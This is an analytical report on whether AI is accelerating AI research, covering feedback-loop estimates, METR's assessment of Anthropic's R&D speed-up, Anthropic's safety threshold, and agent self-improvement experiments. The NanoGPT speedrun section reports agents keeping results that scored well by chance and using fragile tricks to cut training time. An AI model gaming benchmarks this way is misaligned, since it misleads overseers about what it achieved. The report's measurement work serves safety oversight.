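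If each generation improves on the last by the same percentage, a floor on generation time limits the growth rate but doesn't stop growth. Suppose each generation is 50 percent more capable than the one before. At one generation a year, capability grows by 50 percent a year. As AI takes over more of the research and the generation time falls to a month, the annual growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential. If a month is the shortest possible generation, growth then becomes exponential again, at about 130-fold a year (1.5 to the 12th power).

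Ord expects this sequence to end with a further phase in which capability levels off near some ceiling. If each generation added a fixed amount of capability instead of a fixed percentage, growth would be linear once generation times reached their floor. An observer who saw only the period of falling generation times could easily fit a curve that goes to infinity.

Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models learn by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. *What Improves, Who Drives It* also recommends studying the time between improvements, along with their size and cost. Growth can be dangerous even if it isn't singular. Ord points out that AI could make research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, and society would face a decade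 of progress every year.

### What early measurements can't settle

Whether a sum is finite depends on all of its terms, so no finite number of observed gains can settle it. The same is true of generation times. A loop might speed up for its first hundred generations and then reach a minimum generation time, or start slowly and accelerate later. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the equation.

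Such measurements still count as evidence. In Ord's view, an explosion is more likely if researchers find that 1 percent more efficiency speeds up progress by more than 1 percent, and less likely if they find that it speeds up progress by less than 1 percent. But the measurements are noisy, and near the threshold a small error could reverse the prediction. Cunningham and colleagues add that the size of this effect can change over time, which could produce a temporary spurt of growth.

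Accelerating growth is also weaker evidence of a singularity than it may seem. Suppose a measure of AI grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. Ord shows that if this pattern continued forever, the measure would have grown by a factor of roughly e^(0.05t²) after t months. This is faster than any exponential but finite on every date, unlike the hyperbola that might seem to fit the first three months.

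Whether the total is finite can also depend on how progress is measured. Aircraft designers don't have this difficulty because they can weigh an aircraft in kilograms. Suppose an AI system completes 90 percent of the steps in a task correctly, and each new generation halves its error rate. Its accuracy rises to 95 percent, then 97.5 and 98.75. The gains of 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points keep halving, so their total approaches 10 points. Over the same generations, the average number of steps per error rises from 10 to 20, 40 and 80, and keeps doubling without limit.

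Both descriptions are correct, so a finite total on one scale can be an infinite total on another. Ord gives a similar example, in which the average time between failures goes to infinity when reliability reaches 100 percent. He warns that METR's time horizon, which measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, could also go to infinity while the systems still lacked important abilities. Switching between efficiency and its logarithm is less of a problem, because if one grows without limit by a certain date, so does the other, and the test for singular growth gives the same answer.

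## How strong is the AI feedback loop now?

Figures that Cunningham and colleagues published in September 2026 imply a loop strength of about 0.56. If the loop strength were above 1, AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or computing hardware. But several of the inputs to this estimate are little better than guesses. Evidence from inside Anthropic two months later suggests that the loop is getting stronger.

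### The three factors

Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, the hardware they use for experiments, and the AI systems that help them into one quantity, research effort. Loop strength is then the product of three elasticities:

- The return to research is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that eventually follows from 1 percent more research effort.
- The capability response is the percentage gain in capability from 1 percent more efficiency.
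- The research response is the percentage gain in research effort from 1 percent more capability.

When efficiency and effort both grow steadily, the return to research equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that efficiency tripled every year. Research staff and computing hardware also grew roughly threefold a year. With growth rates measured in logarithms, the return is about ln 3/ln 3, or 1. The growth rate of effort is an average of the growth rates of staff and hardware, weighted by how much companies spend on each. Outsiders know little about these weights, but they don't affect the result if staff and hardware grow equally fast.

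Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organization Epoch AI combines each model's scores on many tests into one number. Across the models in Epoch AI's data, doubling the training compute adds about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds just as much, because it lets a company do twice as much with the same hardware. They define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI score, which makes the capability response about 6.5 (4.5/ln 2).

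They had almost no evidence on the research response, so they worked out how large it would have to be. With a return of 1 and a capability response of 6.5, the loop reaches the threshold when

1 × 6.5 × research response = 1

so the research response must be 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra ECI point would have to make research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, for example. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from the older model to the newer one had raised its research productivity by 15 percent.

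### A fourfold uplift over 16 points

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Researchers then had no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive, and an influential 2025 study by Becker and colleagues found that it made them less productive. By April 2026, Anthropic staff were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive, according to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the technical report that accompanies the model).

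If productivity rose from 1 to 4 at a steady rate over those 16 points, each point added

ln 4/16 = 0.087

or about 9 percent. That is below the required 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues stop there, but their equation also gives the loop strength:

1 × 6.5 × 0.087 = 0.56

A loop of constant strength s eventually multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by 1/(1 − s), which is about 2.3 here, where s is 0.56. If outside inputs alone would make efficiency grow by 10 percent a year, feedback would raise that to about 23 percent. By coincidence, an average airliner whose cabin and fuselage do not shrink has the same feedback ratio and growth factor.

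To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make research about 12 times as productive, since e^(16/6.5) is 11.7.

### How far to trust the uplift figures

The fourfold uplift is the weakest of these inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate, because the staff judged their own productivity. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticized the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. Its own earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. In a broader METR survey in 2026, technical workers reported an uplift of only 1.4 to 2. An uplift of 2 over 16 points would imply a loop strength of 0.28.

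The calibration also combines figures for two models. The fourfold uplift comes from the Mythos Preview system card, while the 16 points are Opus 4.8's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Even an accurate figure for staff productivity would overstate the gain in research effort, because research also needs hardware for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

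labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In that model, a fourfold increase in labor multiplies progress by 4^0.55, or about 2.1. Using 2.1 instead of 4 in the calibration lowers the loop strength to 0.31 and the multiplier to about 1.4.

Code output looks like firmer evidence because companies can count it. The number of lines of code each Anthropic engineer added to the company's software per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate what this increase implies for researchers' productivity, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

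Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. If AI made coding instant, engineers could spend all their time on the other work and finish twice as many projects, with twice as much code. An eightfold increase would be possible only if the other work had taken an eighth of their time or less. So either AI also sped up that work, or engineers now write more code per useful result. The second explanation is plausible because teams can try many more ideas when code is quick to write. If good ideas are as rare as before, most of the extra code goes into testing bad ones.

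### How far to trust the return to research

The return to research depends on how fast algorithms are improving, and estimates of that vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list three besides the threefold annual growth that Ho and colleagues found in pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimate 2.5-fold growth for the largest training runs and only 1.5-fold for small ones. Estimates that cover the whole process of building a model are higher, at 3.5-fold from Whitfill and colleagues (2025) and tenfold from Ho (2026). The table shows the calibration repeated with some of these figures, with research effort still growing threefold a year and the uplift still at 9 percent per point.

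| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Uplift per ECI point needed to reach the threshold | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |

Under the highest estimate of algorithmic progress, the loop has already passed the threshold of 1. The conclusion that it is still below 1 therefore depends on which estimate is right, as well as on a survey.

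The growth of research effort is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues leave out the computing hardware that runs AI assistants because they assume companies still spend much less on it than on staff and experiments. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it can't exceed 100 percent, but by July it may have been substantial. If this hardware makes research effort grow faster than threefold a year while efficiency still triples, the return to research is below 1 and the feedback loop is weaker.

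### Naam's much lower estimate

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026) concluded that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. That puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2, which would eventually make efficiency grow only 11 to 25 percent faster than without feedback. Naam's chart of the estimate links to the model from Cunningham and colleagues, so the gap between 0.56 and his range must come from different inputs.

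Estimates based on spending instead of surveys can give such a low figure. A company that spends its research budget efficiently will spend most on the inputs that contribute most. Under Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions, an input's share of spending then equals its elasticity. If AI inference (the computing used to run models) takes 10 percent of the research budget, 1 percent more AI labor raises research effort by 0.1 percent.

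More capable AI also counts as more AI labor. Cunningham and colleagues cite data that imply each ECI point is worth 15 to 30 percent more labor from the same hardware. Multiplying these figures gives

loop strength = 1 × 6.5 × (0.15 to 0.3) × inference share

which is roughly one to two times the inference share. A 10 percent share would put the loop strength at 0.1 to 0.2, exactly Naam's range. To reach 1, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI systems. This method has its own problems, because no company publishes the inference share, and the figure of 15 to 30 percent rests on a 2023 study. Companies may also be spending less on inference than they should, if AI has become useful faster than they could adjust their budgets.

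Naam gives other reasons for doubt. He argues that real AI research is harder than the tests that models do well on, and that improvements become harder to find. Companies must use exponentially more resources just to keep up their pace, he says, and may also need better AI just to maintain it. He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration. He still expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog Noahpinion, calls himself agnostic about an explosion and thinks AI will probably become superhuman at most things either way.

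The argument about resources depends on the choice of scale. On the ECI, each additional point requires about 17 percent more effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company that gains the same number of points every year must therefore increase its effective compute exponentially, even if improvements aren't getting harder to find. Loop strength doesn't depend on the scale. If each point represented twice as much capability, the capability response would halve and the research response would double, leaving their product unchanged.

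Naam published his essay in late September 2026, and his claim about acceleration soon met stronger evidence against it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study so far of how much AI speeds up research at an AI company. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, together doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

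METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace of progress had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

The result depends a good deal on how METR analyzed the data, since other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than other developers do. Many of Anthropic's tests were also becoming too easy to reveal differences between its best models.

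The scores of newer, unreleased models also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. They made it hard to sustain a reading that Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in which the public models alone could show a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise little change in pace.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI systems still couldn't make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that they might soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further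 over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep information from other AI developers. The redactions covered Anthropic's own estimates of algorithmic progress, which might have shown which row of the table above is closest to the truth. Access to them might not have ended the disagreement, however, because METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain.

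### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect its overall progress to be twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI rather than faster growth in computing hardware or other inputs.

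Anthropic's public risk report in August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

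In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met it. This statement is partly a forecast, because the company based it on the progress it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this, since expected progress counts as much as observed progress.

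A company can meet Anthropic's threshold without reaching a loop strength of 1, because the test is only whether progress has doubled in speed.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

AI can have caused the doubling only if it was making researchers far more than twice as productive. METR found that growth in training compute, which also improves models, had not sped up. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, therefore estimates that algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 2 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall pace. If labor and research compute matter equally, labor would have to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the labor uplift needed by now at around 10. Informal reports from Anthropic staff give an uplift of about 12.

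Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can't show that AI did. The match with the staff reports makes the assumption more believable, but those reports have the same weaknesses as earlier surveys.

Tadepalli argues that another input, the compute used for experiments, explains much of the change. This research compute is separate from the compute that trains finished models. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to give them more research compute to test their extra ideas. In Greenblatt's model, if research compute grows in proportion to AI's boost to labor, labor accounts for only 55 percent of their combined effect on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80 percent would leave AI with about 44 percent of the acceleration, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

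Loop strength measures what happens when the supply of hardware stays fixed, so that compute counts as an outside input. AI may still have contributed indirectly, since Anthropic might not have bought the compute if its AI systems had been less useful.

A different explanation is that Anthropic caught up with a change in training methods. In 2024, AI developers began to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. They trained these models largely with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Epoch AI found that scores for reasoning models improved about 2 to 3 times as fast as scores for other models on three of the four measures it examined. AI agents weren't yet good enough to have caused that acceleration.

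According to a post by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If AI assistance had then doubled the pace again, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have sped up once, by about the same factor. The blogger suggests that Anthropic's acceleration could simply be the speed-up from reasoning models, arriving a year later than OpenAI's.

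This would fit METR's view that factors other than AI influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's view that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, but the evidence Anthropic redacted includes METR's reasons for that view.

Revenue can also give the appearance of acceleration. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic made up more of the total, the combined growth rate would have risen even if neither company's growth had sped up.

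### The case for a stronger loop

The loop strength of 0.56 is an average over the period since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the research response is rising, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points could hide a much stronger effect in the last few points.

Suppose the uplift rose from 4 to 12 between Mythos Preview and the internal models of autumn 2026, as staff reported. If the newer models score less than about 7 points higher, research productivity rose by more than 15 percent per point, and the loop passed the threshold during that period. If the uplift raises research effort only through labor, with its exponent of 0.55, the gap would have to be less than about 4 points. These calculations take two informal surveys at face value.

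In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also infer that each ECI point has recently been adding more to research productivity than the one before. They estimate from METR's report that AI now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and some of their calculations assume a figure of 1.2 for May 2026. Less than three months before the report, their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November at less than 4 percent. All the forecasters now think AI that can replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027.

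If AI fully automated research and hardware stayed fixed, research effort would rise in proportion to efficiency, so the loop strength would equal the return to research. A return of 1 would put the loop exactly at the threshold. The returns in the table above would give a loop strength between 0.83 and 2.10.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this case in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), drawing on the history of software. Erdil and colleagues had surveyed estimation methods for that history in *Estimating idea production* (2024). According to Cunningham and colleagues, both works estimate that software progress cannot keep accelerating when better software is the only thing that feeds back into research. AI that adds research effort as it improves could change that.

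The main reply has been that more AI labor may not help much without more hardware for experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to measure how well labor can substitute for that hardware, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that the historical return describes a period of steady growth and may not hold once AI has sped up research well beyond its usual pace.

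### How progress can speed up below the threshold

Cotra's calculation implies that efficiency would have to grow up to three times as fast to double overall progress. A loop below the threshold could sustain that growth. If outside inputs keep growing, a constant loop strength of 0.67 eventually makes efficiency grow about three times as fast, since 1/(1 − 0.67) is about 3. Even AI that provided one large boost and then stopped improving could double the pace of progress for a while.

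Suppose that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, and that λ and β in Jones's equation are both 0.5. The table shows the growth rate of efficiency as a multiple of the old growth rate. In the one-time boost column, AI quadruples research effort overnight, and outside inputs then keep growing as before. In the other two columns, the loop strength rises from 0 to the stated value at the start and stays there.

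| Years | One-time fourfold boost | Loop strength 0.67 | Loop strength 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 32 |

After one year, efficiency is growing 1.4 times as fast as before under both the one-time boost and the weaker loop, and twice as fast under the stronger loop. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is wider than the gap between those two rates. By the end of the second year, the boost has mostly worn off because ideas have become harder to find, while growth under the stronger loop is five times its old rate. A real loop could not follow the last column for long, because new models take time to build.

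METR's data cover only the first year of faster progress at Anthropic. A second year at the same pace would count against a one-time boost, unless AI had boosted research again. To show that the loop had passed the threshold, researchers would also need to separate out the effect of additional staff and hardware.

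## Do gains shrink when AI systems are set to improve AI?

In most experiments where AI agents try to improve an AI system, the gains start large and then shrink. But the agent making the improvements usually stays the same throughout, so the shrinking gains show that it is running out of improvements it can find. They are little evidence of what a better agent would find. A few experiments have let the improved system carry out the next round, but they are too small or too noisy to give a reliable feedback ratio.

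### METR's $10,000 runs

METR (2026) tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible on eight AI chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes. METR's agents started from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, and most of the money went on chips for experiments.

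Much of the apparent progress disappeared when METR retested the results. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had merely kept versions that scored well by chance in the first test. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 percent faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about half of GPT-5.5's speed-up and 60 percent of Opus 4.8's. Some of the rest came from fragile tricks, such as stopping training as soon as the model reached the target accuracy.

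METR compared these gains with the cost of human work. It interviewed two leading contestants and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record. Both methods suggested that a 1 percent speed-up takes very roughly 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a speed-up of about 4 percent. METR defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and a human achieve equal gains. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, but these figures depend heavily on the cost of human work. If a 1 percent speed-up took $10,000 of human work, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $14,400.

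GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 stopped improving early. For GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same speed-up, well into the thousands of dollars. Going from $2,000 to $4,000 helped about as much as going from $1,000 to $2,000, so each extra dollar bought about half as much. Gains per dollar that shrink this way behave like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. A few doublings can't show whether the pattern would last.

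Returns fell less for human contestants, who needed about the same amount of work for each 1 percent cut in training time as they brought it down from 3 minutes to 1.5. In Jones's equation, this would put β, the exponent for ideas getting harder to find, close to zero, though METR doubts that it would stay there over a wider range. So the speedrun still had plenty of improvements left, but the agents had trouble finding them. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly rearranging the same few settings. Opus 4.8 kept adjusting dozens of settings after its last useful change.

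### Picking apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples faster than a person but can't reach the top of the tree. The low apples are the improvements the agent can find. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, AI systems have replaced slow loops with faster library calls, which cut training time by about 1.2 percent. People have found most of the deeper improvements, such as Muon, a new optimizer that cut training time by 21 percent.

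If p is the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share left on the tree is

p × e^(−m − h) + (1 − p) × e^(−h)

where m and h measure how much the robot and the person have searched. The robot's work appears only in the first term. If it works alone, h is 0, and the share left on the tree never falls below 1 − p.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples, the first robot can reach 40 of them, and each $1,000 of searching finds half of the reachable apples that remain. After $4,000 of searching, a taller robot that can reach 60 apples replaces the first.

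| Total spending | Robot | Apples picked in this round | Total picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | First | 20 | 20 |
| $2,000 | First | 10 | 30 |
| $3,000 | First | 5 | 35 |
| $4,000 | First | 2.5 | 37.5 |
| $5,000 | Second | 11.3 | 48.8 |
| $6,000 | Second | 5.6 | 54.4 |
| $7,000 | Second | 2.8 | 57.2 |
| $8,000 | Second | 1.4 | 58.6 |

Each robot's gains form a geometric series with a ratio of 0.5, like the rounds of a weight spiral. But this ratio only measures how fast a robot strips its part of the tree. Dividing the same work into $500 rounds would raise the ratio to 0.71 without making the robot any better.

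A second run of an agent adds less than the first because few easy improvements are left. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that, as of March 2026, an agent's total contribution to a well-studied problem is equivalent to between a week and a month of professional work. They expect each new model to bring another burst of progress. Companies release models so often that overall progress would probably be fairly smooth.

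The result can change if the robot grows taller by eating the apples. Suppose that reaching one unit higher brings d new apples within reach, and that each apple makes the next robot k units taller. An extra unit of height then leads to another dk units, then (dk)², and so on. The number dk is a true feedback ratio because the robot changes. Cunningham and Shetty find that progress sustains itself without human help if dk is above 1. If dk stays constant below 1, the robots stop growing. The outcome therefore depends on how many apples hang just out of reach, which can't be inferred from one robot's declining harvest.

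METR's curves only partly fit the simple model. If all the improvements within an agent's reach were equally easy to find, its gain per doubling of budget would rise and then collapse toward zero. The newer AI models' gains had not collapsed after they had spent thousands of dollars, perhaps because some of the improvements within their reach are much harder to find than others.

### Why a component near its limit must flatten

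Some targets limit how much even a perfect improver could gain. Suppose a training program has a hardware efficiency of 50 percent, meaning it performs half as many calculations per second as its chips can. Changes to the code can make the same calculations run at most twice as fast. The table shows what happens if each round of work removes half of the remaining waste.

| Round | Hardware efficiency | Speed-up in this round | Total speed-up |
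|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | – | 1.00 |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 1.50 |
| 2 | 87.5% | 17% | 1.75 |
| 3 | 93.8% | 7% | 1.88 |
| 4 | 96.9% | 3% | 1.94 |

A better improver would approach the limit in fewer rounds, but the limit would still be 2. Even a loop with very strong feedback would produce a flat curve for this one program.

Speeding up one component of a process can save no more than the time that component takes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that uses Gemini models to propose algorithms and keeps the ones that score best. The agent sped up an important piece of the code that trains Gemini by 23 percent, which shortened the whole training process by 1 percent. That piece must have taken only about 5 percent of the training time, so even making it infinitely fast could not have saved more than that.

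Researchers can get past such limits by changing the calculation or working on another component. The speedrun's contestants made training about 33 times as fast on the same type and number of chips. Faster code alone could have achieved that only if the original program had run at 3 percent efficiency or less. That limit doesn't apply to Muon, because it changes how the model learns from its data.

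### When the improver stays the same

An engineer who keeps trimming one seat will save less weight each time whether the aircraft's growth factor is 2 or 15, so the shrinking savings don't reveal the growth factor. Experiments with a fixed AI improver have the same limitation, because the improver's gains can't speed up its own work. In Burtsev's terms, such experiments can measure something like the hardening rate σ for one task, but not the recursive gain a or the transmitted fraction χ.

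The best-known experiment of this kind is "autoresearch", by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Karpathy's agent had run 700 experiments on the training of a small language model in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy had missed all 20 when working by hand, but did not consider them groundbreaking research. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that when he applied them to a somewhat larger model, the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. This is an 11 percent reduction, or an average of just over half a percent per improvement. These totals don't show whether the later improvements were smaller than the earlier ones.

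*CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave five leading AI models 24 hours and four chips to improve a small AI agent, and recorded the gains from each round. The models could retrain the agent or rewrite its scaffold, the software around it. In runs that made progress, the first version a model submitted for testing typically produced about three quarters of the total gain. That first version was the largest single step in 25 of 28 runs.

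If the later gains had followed a geometric series, the ratio would have been about 0.25. By comparison, the first round of an average airliner's weight spiral delivers less than a quarter of the final saving. But the same AI model was in charge of every round, so 0.25 isn't a feedback ratio. The rounds were also unequal, because the first included all the work before the first submission and started from a system that scored almost zero. Just making the small agent's tools usable could bring a large gain that no later round could repeat.

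One part of the experiment resembles the weight spiral more closely. In a run by GPT-6 Astra, training let the small agent solve five more tasks out of 51. Astra then changed the scaffold, and the trained version solved four fewer tasks than the untrained one. Retraining it for the new scaffold restored a gain of four tasks. As in an aircraft, a change to one part made it worth adjusting another. But the new scaffold made the earlier training harmful, whereas a lighter seat still helps after the wing is made smaller.

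*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer experiment at the company Weco AI. Their system, AIDE², rewrites the code of an AI research agent, tests each version on a set of research tasks, and builds on the best version so far. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. The gains came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. Despite the paper's title, this run also had a fixed improver. Weco's production agent proposed every rewrite, and the improved agents never took over that job.

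Luck alone could explain why five of the seven gains came in the first half of the run, so the pattern may not reflect diminishing returns. If the rewrites made no real difference and the scores varied at random, the second agent would have a 1 in 2 chance of beating all the earlier ones, the third 1 in 3, and the hundredth 1 in 100. These chances add up to an average of 4.2 new bests per run, or slightly fewer if some rewrites crash. Weco's three runs produced seven, four and two, an average of 4.3, so the number of accepted rewrites is no evidence of sustained improvement.

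Tests on other tasks are more convincing. On four benchmarks not used in the selection, the final agent matched or beat Weco's production agent, which took two years of human work. But the version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four, so the gains of the second half did not carry over to every benchmark.

More agents of the same kind may not help much. Bobadilla-Suarez and Suh (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that an agent revising its own work will face diminishing returns until the set of changes it can reach grows. Choosing the best answer from several copies only reaches the same ceiling faster. They tested 30 agents from one model family on 55 tasks. On 23 of the tasks, most of the agents failed, and on at least one, all of them did. They also found that in 401 real development sessions, the amount of code changed fell steadily from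 one commit (a saved set of changes) to the next. Programmers showed the same pattern before they had AI tools, so it isn't unique to AI. Bobadilla-Suarez and Suh have proposed an experiment to test their argument but have not run it.

### Better models on the same task

A better model often goes much further on a task where an older one got stuck. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up the same program for training a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Unless the models also found ways to do fewer calculations, the original program must have run at less than 2 percent of its possible speed. It would then have had far more room for improvement than a well-tuned program.

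CoEvoBench supports the same conclusion. With the same time and chips, GPT-6 Astra raised the larger target agent's average score by 30 points, while Kimi K3 raised it by 7. The apple-picking model predicts this kind of gap, because a more capable AI can find improvements that a weaker one can't, just as a taller robot can reach higher apples.

Neither result measures a feedback loop. Each new Claude model starts from the same slow program, not from its predecessor's faster version. Anthropic's results also don't show how much of Mythos Preview's skill came from research by earlier models. Human researchers, more computing power and better data also contributed to the model.

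In another Anthropic experiment, a team of Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 percent meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents reached 97 percent after a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. Even a far more capable team could gain only about 3 more points on that scale. There was still progress to make on the problem itself, because the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

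People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Research outside such experiments depends more on deciding what to try, and models have improved more slowly at that. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had made an unproductive choice and asked models to suggest a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session turned out, judged the answers. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and the suggestion from Mythos Preview 64 percent of the time. Because the researcher's choice had room for improvement in every case, these figures don't show that either model has better judgment than the researchers overall.

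### When the improved system does the next round

AlphaEvolve, an agent powered by Gemini models, was an early case of an AI system whose discoveries helped to train its own successor. Google DeepMind also reported that one of AlphaEvolve's scheduling rules freed up 0.7 percent of Google's computing power worldwide. But these are single gains, and the announcement includes no second round to compare them with. If the loop strength is 0.56, as Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply, a 1 percent gain in efficiency would eventually lead to a further 0.56 percent. That effect would be too small to detect among all the other changes between two versions of Gemini.

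*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that changing the improver matters. A coding agent rewrote its own tools and working methods 80 times, and the new versions then made further rewrites. Its success rate on SWE-bench, which tests agents on fixing real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes and also found improvements in the early rounds, but its gains soon tapered off.

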